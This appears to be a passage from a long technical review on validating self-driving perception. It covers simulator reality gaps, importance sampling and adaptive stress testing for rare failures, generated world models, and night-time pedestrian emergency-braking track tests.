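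Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey of 235 studies. These disagreements reveal errors without any real test. If two simulators give opposite verdicts in 8% of cases, at least one of them must be wrong in at least 4% of all cases. Agreement doesn't show that either simulator is right, because both may contain the same mistake.

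Two recent approaches try to use this. Digital siblings combines the predictions of several simulators, and MultiSim searches for failures across them. The survey points out that neither has established that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical tests. The digital-siblings work, for example, used another simulation, a digital twin of a small model car, as its reference.

### A model car in two rooms

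Because real tests are expensive, some researchers use small-scale cars. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared lane-keeping models on a small physical car with the same models on a simulated copy of that car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical car.

Stocco later took part in a more detailed experiment that looked for the reasons. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles. They ran each test in up to four ways:

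- fully real;
- fully simulated;
- with a real car that received simulated sensor signals;
- in mixed reality, with a real car and real sensor signals into which software inserted simulated obstacles.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of the first room, that steered directly from camera images. The other used no learned perception; it grouped nearby depth points into obstacles and planned a path around them.

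Both systems completed every run in all four settings when the obstacles stood in plain view on straight sections. The researchers then put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. They also tested in a second room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting an obstacle.

| | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
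|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-point system, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

For the same neural network, the simulator produced only false alarms in the first room and missed every failure in the second. No single safety margin could correct both errors, since a margin strict enough for the second room would produce even more false alarms in the first.

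Much of the error came from the sensor signals. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, with a turning radius about 45% too small on left turns. Using a real car removed that error, but the network still failed all five runs near the bend when it received simulated images. It had learned from real camera images, and the simulated ones looked too different. The researchers think the simulated images of the second room probably lacked the visual changes that confused the network in the real one.

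When the depth-point system's planner received the exact positions of the obstacles instead of relying on perception, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. Perception had therefore caused the four earlier failures in reality, and the simulated depth signal was too clean to reproduce them. Four failures in eight real runs against none in eight simulated runs would occur by chance about 8% of the time, but the test with exact positions makes chance a much less likely explanation.

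Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real tests in all three rows, but it needs a real car in a real place, and it can only insert obstacles that somebody has modelled. The experiment was small, with a slow model car, simple tracks and a simulator whose images were not especially realistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though to a different degree.

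### How accurate simulated sensor signals are

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the simulated signals with real ones, scoring images by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Simulated camera images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed images scored 0.93. The second score overstates how realistic the simulated parts are, because most of a mixed image is the real camera picture.

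For the depth sensor, the average error was about 11 centimetres in simulation and 4 in mixed reality. The largest errors were about 1.07 and 0.71 metres respectively, for a sensor with a range of only 5 metres. An average error of 11 centimetres can seem acceptable even if the points that lie on an obstacle are off by a metre.

Accuracy also depended on where the obstacle stood. When the researchers inserted a single virtual obstacle, its position in the depth signal was off by 3 centimetres at a distance of 40 centimetres and by 12 at 160. With two obstacles side by side, the boxes around them in the mixed camera image overlapped the real ones by 75% at the shorter distance and only 29% at the longer one. The researchers suspect that lens distortion near the edges of the image contributed. A manufacturer that checked its simulator only with single, nearby obstacles in the middle of the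 image would get a much better result than one that also checked the edges.

Of the 235 studies in the survey, 105 dealt with perception, including 56 on cameras alone, 23 on lidar alone and 10 on radar alone. The most informative designs change as little as possible between the simulated and real tests. One lidar study kept the scenario and the movements of the road users the same, so that any remaining difference came from the sensing. Several others measured real sensors in spray, fog or artificial rain.

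Comparisons like these usually rely on recordings, so they are open-loop and can't show how a late detection changes the rest of the drive.

### The same output from different evidence

A perception model can also give the same answer for a real image and a simulated one while relying on different parts of the picture. For example, it may steer by the lane lines in the real image and by the edge of the pavement in the simulated one. The answers match as long as the lines and the pavement edge are parallel.

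Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, developed a way to detect this. They used KITTI's real street recordings and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of the same streets in computer graphics and matches the camera's position frame by frame. They trained ten image generators to produce synthetic versions of the streets from the virtual frames, then compared 96 real frames with each generator's synthetic counterparts.

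Three fixed models processed every image. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the area where the car could drive, and one marked lane lines. The 96 frames, ten generators and three models gave 2,880 comparisons.

To find the evidence behind an output, the method asks which small change to the image would alter it. It starts with the original image *x* and adjusts the pixels over 60 or 80 steps to produce an altered image *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

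(*s*(*x′*) − *t*)² + *w* × mean|*x′* − *x*| + *λ* × TV(*x′*)

Here *s* is a single number that summarises the model's output, such as the steering value, and *t* is the original output shifted by 0.1. The first term moves the output towards the shifted value. The second keeps the altered image close to the original, and the third, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, discourages speckled changes. The weights *w* and *λ* set the strength of the second and third terms. Among the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the shift, the method keeps the one with the smallest change. It treats the pixels that changed most as decisive.

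The method averages these changes within each cell of a 16 by 16 grid, producing one map for the real image and one for the synthetic image. The distance between the two maps is the average squared difference between matching cells. In a simplified map with four cells, for the left lane line, the right lane line, the pavement and the sky, the method might change both lane lines by 0.04 in the real image, but the right lane line and the sky by 0.04 in the synthetic image. The distance is then (0.04² + 0 + 0 + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008, even if the steering angle is the same for both images. A second measure groups the cells by what they show. Averaged over the collection, poles, traffic lights and vegetation influenced the outputs less in synthetic images than in real ones.

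Safaei and colleagues checked that the method could detect a model known to use the wrong evidence. They trained one copy of the steering model to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch so that both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original model's. The evidence maps still differed. The patch-reading copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the other copy's map was.

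In the main experiment, output agreement was a poor predictor of evidence agreement. If better output agreement always came with a smaller evidence distance, the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. It was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where better output agreement came with slightly worse evidence agreement. On 60 further pairs from two streets that the generators had not been trained on, all three correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02, which is practically zero.

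The researchers also counted cases that ranked high for both apparent fidelity and mismatch in evidence, and found 426 of 2,880, or 14.8%. This count depends on where they drew the line in each ranking, and 13.5% would have met the same rule if the two rankings had been unrelated, so the result does not mean that about 15% of simulated tests are misleading. It does show that choosing faithful-looking images did not reduce mismatches in evidence.

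The ranking combined output agreement with similarity to the computer-graphics frame that the generator was meant to imitate, so an image could rank as "faithful-looking" partly because it resembled Virtual KITTI instead of the real street. The outputs also did not agree very well, with the drivable areas in real and synthetic images overlapping by an average of only 38% to 58%, depending on the generator. The generator with the best overlap was one of three that the researchers regarded as failures because their images were so poor.

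A more serious doubt is whether the evidence maps are reliable. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the analysis on the further pairs with a different method of finding evidence, the two methods ranked the drivable-area cases in much the same order (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly agreed on steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). A poor measure will correlate weakly with everything, so some of the near-zero results may reflect the method's weakness. The patch experiment counts against this explanation for steering, but a similar experiment did not work for the other two models.

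The study used still images from one camera, and the 96 pairs came from only three streets. The synthetic images came from image generators rather than a driving simulator, and the experiment did not measure whether a car would crash. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a screen, to flag simulated tests for closer inspection when the distance is large. A small distance does not show that a test is valid. The screen takes about a second per image for each model, which is fast enough for wide use. Making generators preserve the evidence looks harder, since those trained to do so were not significantly better than the basic one.

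### Agreement on ordinary scenes and rare ones

Developers check simulators against real tests mostly on ordinary scenes, because those are the recordings they have. An average over these checks can hide complete failure on a rare object. If 10 of 10,000 comparisons involve a handcart, a simulator that is wrong only on those 10 still scores 99.9%.

A simulator's errors are also less likely to change the test result in ordinary scenes. Suppose simulated images raise a detector's confidence by ten percentage points compared with real ones, and the software discards detections below 50%. A pedestrian in plain view scores 98% in simulation and 88% on the street, so the car detects the pedestrian in both. A handcart scores 55% in simulation and 45% on the street, so the simulated car stops and the real one doesn't.

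The experiments show this pattern even with obstacles that are not especially rare. The model car's easy layout gave identical results in all four settings, so a developer who tested only that layout would have thought the simulator reliable. In the GoMentum tests, none of the five runs of clearly safe cases was unsafe, while one of the ten runs of marginal cases was. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

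More paired tests with unusual objects would help, and they may take less work than expected. If a simulated handcart test and its real counterpart agree in all of 29 different situations, a developer can be 95% confident that they agree in at least 90% of such situations. At the GoMentum team's pace of about 25 runs a day, 29 runs would take just over a day, and testing ten kinds of object would take about 12 days. Setting up a different situation for every run would take longer, but a large company could afford it for any object on its list.

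Most published studies measure something less direct. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements in their 235 studies into four families: sensor signals, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor comparisons appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in only 34. Of the 61 studies that use more than one family, nine use at least three, and only three of those use all four. A study needs more than one family to show whether a sensor error changes how the car drives, or which error was responsible for a collision. It must also test whether one measurement affects the other, because reporting both image quality and collision rates doesn't establish a link between them.

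The survey calls for collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, with routine scenarios kept separate from those near the limit. Researchers would have to run many of these tests from scratch, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public data, code or other test material.

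## Searching simulations for rare failures

The best argument for testing rare events in simulation is that engineers can both search for them and estimate how often they would cause a collision on the road. Even an imperfect simulator lets engineers choose what happens, so they don't have to drive for years until a handcart appears. A program can rerun an encounter thousands of times with small changes, keep the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and reach combinations of events that a test fleet might never meet. Engineers can then use importance sampling to make the estimate.

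### Importance sampling

Suppose a handcart appears in one of every million encounters on the road, and the car hits it 5% of the time. One encounter in 20 million then ends in a handcart collision. Engineers who simulated encounters at their natural frequency would need a billion to see about 50 of these collisions. If they put a handcart in one of every ten encounters, they would need only 10,000, because about 1,000 would include a handcart and about 50 of those would end in a collision.

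To convert this into a rate for the road, the engineers multiply each result by a weight, which is the encounter's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test:

estimated collision rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *C*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of simulated encounters and *xᵢ* is one of them. *C*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if it ended in a collision and 0 if it didn't, *P*(*xᵢ*) is its probability on the road, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is its probability in the test. A handcart encounter has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The weights of the fifty collisions add up to 0.0005, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.00000005, or one in 20 million. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 27 million to one in 15 million. The engineers reached this precision with 100,000 times fewer simulations.

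That saving applies only to handcarts. If none of the other 9,000 encounters ends in a collision, they rule out only a collision rate above about one in 3,000 for everything else.

A program that concentrates tests on suspected dangers may also make another dangerous situation a thousand times rarer in the test than on the road. One collision in that situation would have a weight of 1,000 and could outweigh the rest of the results. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the assurance company DNV, describes a safeguard called a defensive mixture, in which testers draw some situations from the targeted set and the rest from normal operation. If 10% come from normal operation, no situation can be more than ten times rarer in the test than on the road, so no weight can exceed ten.

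### When the assumed frequency is wrong

The calculation takes *P* as given. Suppose handcarts appear in one of every 100,000 encounters, ten times as often as the engineers assumed. The true collision rate is one in 2 million, but the test still gives one in 20 million, with the same confidence interval. More simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Once better road data is available, the engineers can easily correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without rerunning the simulations.

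Assuming a frequency of zero is worse. If the engineers believe that handcarts never appear where the car will operate, the weight is 0/0.1, or zero, and 50 simulated collisions add nothing to the estimate. In practice, nobody would simulate an object they had ruled out, so there would be no collisions to discard.

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as *q* is above zero wherever a collision can really happen. But a developer can check this condition only against its own assumed *P*, so the check cannot reveal an object that is missing from *P*. DNV accepts that any guarantee from the method depends on an appropriate description of normal operation and a simulator that matches the real system well enough. It argues that such evidence is still valuable when the assumptions are explicit and others can challenge them. That is reasonable for assumptions about how often it rains,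 which people can look up, but it is hard to challenge an assumption that nobody knows they have made.

### Steering a simulator towards a collision

Importance sampling works best when engineers already know roughly where the failures are. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three aims for a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

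Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step of the car simulation, a learning program chose how the pedestrian accelerated and how much error to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

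The program learned from a score. A run without a collision lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so the program scored better when it brought them closer together. It also lost log(1 + *M*) points at each step, where *M* measured how far the chosen movements and errors were from those expected under an assumed probability model. A collision itself carried no penalty, so the best possible score went to the collision that needed the least unusual behaviour.

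The search found collisions by exploiting a flaw in the driving rule, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues knew the rule was unsafe and used it to show that the method worked. A developer whose system had a less obvious flaw would get the same kind of result, a short sequence of plausible events that ends in a crash.

Many of these sequences are not very useful. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the method tends to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and to keep finding the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the score and obtained a more varied set of failures.

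Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem by calculating the test cases directly. For situations such as merging or crossing a junction, they worked out the positions and speeds at which a safe manoeuvre is only just possible, then tested four open-source autopilots there. The tests revealed software failures, traffic violations and crashes, all of them avoidable. They argue that success in the most critical cases implies success in easier ones. This makes sense for a planner, since a car that can merge into a small gap can presumably merge into a larger one, but it does not hold for a perception model, which may recognise a distant bus and then miss a closer one that has turned by ten degrees.

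In both the crossing and the junction tests, the simulator gave the driving software a description of its surroundings instead of images. Researchers often do this, according to Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, because a camera image or lidar scan contains so many numbers that searching it directly for dangerous errors is very difficult. Their method searches for errors in what the perception software reports, such as a pedestrian's position being a metre too far to the left, and estimates the probability of each error from earlier simulation runs.

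This kind of search can show which perception errors would be dangerous, which engineers can use to decide what to improve. It can't show whether a mesh handcart would cause such an error unless the earlier runs included an accurate simulation of one.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, searched for failures in perception itself. They used a physics-based method to add rain, fog and snow to lidar data from real drives, then looked for likely sequences of disturbances that made object tracking or motion prediction fail. Their search found failures with smaller disturbances than the methods they compared it with. Because it relied on recorded drives, it could only include road users that the recording cars had met.

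### A commercial system with its own perception

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha searched for failures in openpilot, a complete commercial system from Comma AI that assists drivers on highways. More than 4,500 vehicles had it at the time. The researchers adapted openpilot to run with the CARLA simulator. Openpilot's own neural networks processed the simulated camera images, so the test included the real perception software but not a real camera or scene.

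Each simulation placed openpilot among five other cars on a kilometre of highway for up to ten seconds. A program varied 426 numbers, which set the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and how the other cars drove. A run counted as a failure if openpilot's car crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a crash at its current speed.

To find these failures, the researchers used multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. In a simplified version, a program runs 1,000 simulations, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash and makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of them. It then keeps the closest 100 of those and repeats the process. If reaching a failure takes four rounds, the probability of a failure is about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. The researchers then trained another model on these failures, used it to generate more, and weighted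 the results to match the original frequencies.

They estimated about one failure per 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. They report that ordinary random testing would need about 100 times as many simulations for the same precision. Their reference random test had about 160,000 runs, which would include only about 16 failures at that rate, so the reference rate could be anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 17,000.

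Most of the failures came from the vision system, which in heavy rain or direct sunlight became uncertain about lane edges and the vehicles ahead. In one run, openpilot failed to detect a blue car ahead and rear-ended it. Norden and colleagues argue that developers should give priority to ordinary, more frequent failures like this one. Their argument is a reason not to judge a test by how strange its obstacles are.

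The 1,250-mile figure is less useful than the list of failures. CARLA had no radar model, so openpilot ran without the radar that most of its users had, and there was no driver to intervene. The researchers' weather formulas also produce rain in about 42% of simulations, far more often than on most highways. Engineers could correct for this with weather records, but the results would still depend on how CARLA draws glare and raindrops. Norden and colleagues point out that no search can correct for unrealistic rendering.

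### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues claim much larger savings. They say their method can evaluate a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal simulated traffic can.

In this method, the surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but a neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The network is hard to train because almost all driving is uneventful and contains no information about how crashes happen. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no move by the surrounding vehicles would noticeably affect the chance of a crash, which in one experiment was 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data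 did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 310 tests with the new method, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Feng and colleagues checked this with 234 million normal simulations, which would have included about 37 crashes at a rate of one in 6.3 million. To measure the crash rate to within 30%, the new method needed an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer.

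A search that learns can also miss failures, because a network that never makes a move that causes a crash can't learn that the move is dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that one version of their training underestimated the crash rate. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

The largest reductions in the number of tests come from two tracks in Michigan, where a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source Autoware software drove among virtual vehicles. Estimating its crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each to reach the same precision with normal traffic. To keep the work manageable, the researchers used simplified traffic models on the tracks, so these crash rates don't represent real traffic.

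The simulator also sent the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car by radio. Although the researchers could draw those vehicles into the camera images, the driving software took their positions from the radio messages. The test therefore involved a real car steering on real asphalt, but it did not test the car's perception of other vehicles.

| | What the researchers varied | What the driving software received |
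|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | Pedestrian's movements, measurement errors | Positions and speeds with errors added |
| Li and colleagues | Positions and speeds of vehicles | Description of the surroundings |
| Delecki and colleagues | Rain, fog and snow | Real lidar data with simulated weather |
| Norden and colleagues | Weather and traffic | Simulated camera images |
| Feng and colleagues | Manoeuvres of other vehicles | Exact positions from the simulator |

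Only the lidar and openpilot studies could have revealed a new perception failure. The biggest savings come from a study that could not.

### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why rare events are difficult for both training and testing. The "curse of rarity" arises when dangerous events are very rare and describing a driving situation takes a very large number of variables. The data then contains little information about the dangerous events, and even less as the car becomes safer.

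In training, a model adjusts its parameters according to an average over many examples. If only one example in a million is relevant, the rest add noise to that average. Liu and Feng show, under simplifying assumptions, that the average then has at least a million times the variance it would have if engineers used only the relevant examples. They note that in safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

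Importance sampling also becomes less efficient as the number of variables grows, because an encounter's weight is the product of the weights at every time step. Suppose a program alters the traffic at each of 100 steps, and each alteration multiplies the weight by either 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The weights average 1, but most are far smaller and a few exceed 100, so 10,000 simulations provide about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. If the program alters only five steps, the same 10,000 provide about as much as 8,200. This is why Feng and colleagues let their network alter the traffic only at selected moments.

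Liu and Feng also argue that it doesn't matter whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. That seems right for estimating a failure rate but less convincing for repairing a car. Koopman's two lists of surprises had the same total rate, yet the cars were very different once engineers had fixed everything they had seen.

It is also unclear how to apply the dense method to perception. A program can calculate from positions and speeds whether two vehicles are close enough for the next move to matter, and discard everything else. No comparable formula identifies the images that a particular model will get wrong. Liu and Feng acknowledge that identifying the rare events is difficult and depends on the task. They suggest several remedies, including collecting or generating more data on rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and reducing how often dangerous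 situations arise, for example with roadside sensors.

### Unusual objects in reconstructed and generated worlds

A search can only vary what the simulator contains, so the source of its objects matters. Reconstructed scenes depend mainly on recordings, which contain few unusual cases. Tech Brew reports that, according to the chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, less than 1% of the driving data the company collects is useful.

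Generated worlds could be much richer. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that it says can generate "virtually any scene", as both camera images and lidar signals. Its examples include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded street with floating furniture. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model can also generate an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's fleet has never encountered one, but the model is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a huge and varied collection of video.

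A world model that also learns from ordinary videos is an advance on one trained only on a single company's drives. Mesh handcarts presumably appear in plenty of those videos, so the model could generate one even if no Waymo car had ever recorded it.

Someone still has to request a rare object, such as a handcart, for it to appear in a simulation. According to Ars Technica's report, *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, engineers create Waymo's simulations with simple prompts and driving inputs. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball as an edge case. He thinks trying to collect every edge case doesn't work because cars keep meeting new ones. In his view, cars need to be able to reason about situations they haven't seen.

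A developer could have another program write the prompts, so that the tests no longer depended on what its engineers thought of. Ten thousand prompts about objects in the road would probably include several that no engineer would have suggested. But they would not provide a *P* for the importance-sampling formula. The video model's own frequencies could not provide it either, because elephants are much more common in videos than on American roads.

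It is also uncertain whether a car would react to a generated elephant as it would to a real one. Waymo's examples come from the developer itself and show only what the model can generate. The generated lidar signals are especially uncertain for unfamiliar objects. According to The Decoder, additional training translates what the model learned from ordinary video into lidar output for Waymo's sensors. If nobody has recorded an elephant with those sensors, the model has to extrapolate the elephant's lidar points from other objects.

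Independent evidence from other tools is mixed. Safaei and colleagues found that a perception model could rely on different evidence in real and synthetic images, but in ReactBench-AD, brief training on edited scenes carried over to real ones. The Fail2Drive results come only from simulation, so they don't show how the same models would respond to real animals.

Developers could check whether generated objects are good substitutes for real ones without recording a real elephant. They could choose an object their cars have recorded many times, such as a wheelchair, and train a version of the world model without any of those recordings. They could then use that version to generate wheelchairs and compare the perception model's detections with those from the real recordings, at matching distances and in similar light. If the detection rates agreed for wheelchairs and for 20 other objects left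 out in the same way, developers would have some reason to trust tests that use a generated elephant.

Such accuracy matters less if a developer uses the generated worlds only for training, the purpose Google DeepMind described in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo catches world model fever*.

### What a search can and cannot reach

Search is best at finding unknown failures that are new combinations of things already in the simulator. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated without having to script the sequence, one vehicle cut in front of the car, another changed lanes and a third accelerated, and together they boxed it in. The openpilot search likewise combined sun, traffic and speed in ways an engineer might never have tried by hand. This answers much of the objection that designed tests contain only what someone has anticipated, because a search can find a crash that nobody foresaw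 even when people anticipated each element of it.

The physical effects a simulator models, as well as the objects it contains, limit which failures a search can find. The kangaroos in Koopman's example confused a car because their feet leave the ground when they hop. A simulator in which kangaroos glide along the road would never reproduce that failure, however many speeds, distances and kinds of weather a program tried.

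Olson's disco ball poses the same difficulty for lidar, because its small mirrors reflect laser pulses in many directions. If the simulated lidar treats every surface as matt, a million simulations will be less informative than half an hour of testing a real sensor with a disco ball.

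## Closed-track tests and what they leave out

On a closed track, engineers don't have to model how headlights reflect off a coat or how well tyres grip, because the car's own camera films the coat and its own brakes slow it down. But people have to build and reset every scene, which limits the number of runs. The GoMentum team did about 25 in a day. Organisations that rate new cars work on a similar scale. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* covers 5,894 usable runs by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, on 212 vehicles, or about 28 runs per vehicle.

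The most detailed public results concern pedestrian emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when its driver fails to react to someone in the road. The collision rates in these tests don't apply to driverless cars, which usually have more sensors and computing power. The tests are still relevant because the braking systems also depend on perception trained to recognise people.

### One crossing, step by step

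AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a typical night test. About an hour after sunset, a driver drives the car along a straight, dry road at 40 km/h, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. A 1.8-metre dummy with moving limbs represents an average adult man. It stands on a low, satellite-guided platform 4 metres to the side of the car's path.

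The platform speeds up over the first metre and covers the other three at a walking pace of 5 km/h. If the platform accelerates evenly, the dummy takes about 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path, so it sets off when the car is about 40 metres away. The platform receives the car's position by radio and times its movement so that the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy if the car didn't brake.

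The driver holds the accelerator steady until the car gives a warning, then releases it within half a second and does nothing else. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver has not braked. A run counts only if the car stays within 1.6 km/h of its set speed and the dummy stays within 10 centimetres of its path, among other limits. The team collects at least five valid runs, recording any warning, any automatic braking, and either the impact speed or the closest distance.

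The IIHS rating test is similar. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, an adult dummy crosses in the dark in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 miles per hour (about 19 or 40 km/h). In other runs, an adult dummy stands near the edge of the lane at night, or a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* adds that the surrounding light must stay below 1 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and that the score depends on the average speed reduction over five runs. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

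Testers have good reasons for choosing this scene. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues compared rating tests with German and Swedish crash records. Pedestrians crossing the path of a car going straight ahead accounted for 52% to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes, depending on the data used, and 63% to 82% of the fatal ones. In reconstructed German crashes of this kind, the cars averaged 37 km/h one second before impact if the pedestrian came from the right and 43 km/h if from the left, so a test at 40 km/h is realistic. However, AAA's dummy walks in plain view, whereas something obstructed the view in about 41% of the German crossing crashes.

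Five runs are also very few. A car that avoids the dummy in all five could still hit it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test is useful because a real car can behave differently under the same conditions. In AAA's night test, a 2024 Honda Accord stopped in time twice, hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h once, and hit it at full speed twice without any warning.

### Clothing meant to make people visible

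Night tests matter because, according to AAA, about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites research showing that pedestrian emergency braking reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but gives no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Kidd and Spivey's own study, for IIHS, tested whether brighter streets or more conspicuous clothing would help.

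They used three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three systems relied on one or more cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy walked out from the near or far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing;
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket;
- black clothing with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a walking person;
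- white clothing.

The researchers tested every outfit with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends for crossings. These runs used low beams, and a few more used high beams with the dummy in black. They ran each combination up to three times, but fewer if the car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly slowed almost to a stop.

| | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average speed reduction |
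|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda never slowed for the strips either, but in the dark it slowed more for the jacket (53%) than for plain black clothing (30%). With 20 lux of street lighting, it slowed less for the jacket (62%) than for black clothing (84%). The Subaru's only collision was with the dummy in strips.

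According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the official night test, while the Forester had earned the top rating, "superior", and IIHS had not rated the CX-5. With low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V also failed to slow for the dummy in black, so clothing does not explain all of its poor results. The test under street lighting gives a fairer comparison, because the CR-V slowed there for black clothing and for white clothing but not for either reflective outfit, although the dummy, the headlights and the crossing were the same. The official test could not have revealed this because its dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers.

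The result resembles Koopman's case of people in bright yellow, but these testers published figures. They still don't know the cause. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person. They also warn that standard dummies may encourage developers to design for a narrow range of appearances, and they recommend varying the clothing in official tests.

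With only three models and a few runs per combination, the researchers did no statistical tests. The overall collision rate of 59% isn't an estimate of the rate on the road, because the researchers chose how often each outfit appeared.

The dummy itself may also have contributed. Engineers train cameras and radars on real people, so a detector that recognizes a standard dummy as a person may stop doing so when the dummy's appearance changes. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues left clothing out of their own track tests in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* for this reason. A car that misses a dummy in reflective strips therefore wouldn't necessarily miss a road worker wearing them. A developer could check this safely by filming a worker in the same clothes from a car that stops well short, then running the perception software on the recording.

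### AAA's night tests in 2019 and 2025

In 2019, AAA ran the night crossing test four times with each of four car models. None of the cars gave a warning or braked, and all 16 runs ended in a collision at about full speed. In 2025, AAA tested newer versions of the same models, and they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs.

AAA also repeated the 2025 test with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the US standard for high-visibility workwear. Kidd and Spivey had put their strips on black clothing, but real workwear is usually fluorescent. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy at night.

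| | 2019, standard clothing | 2025, standard clothing | 2025, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

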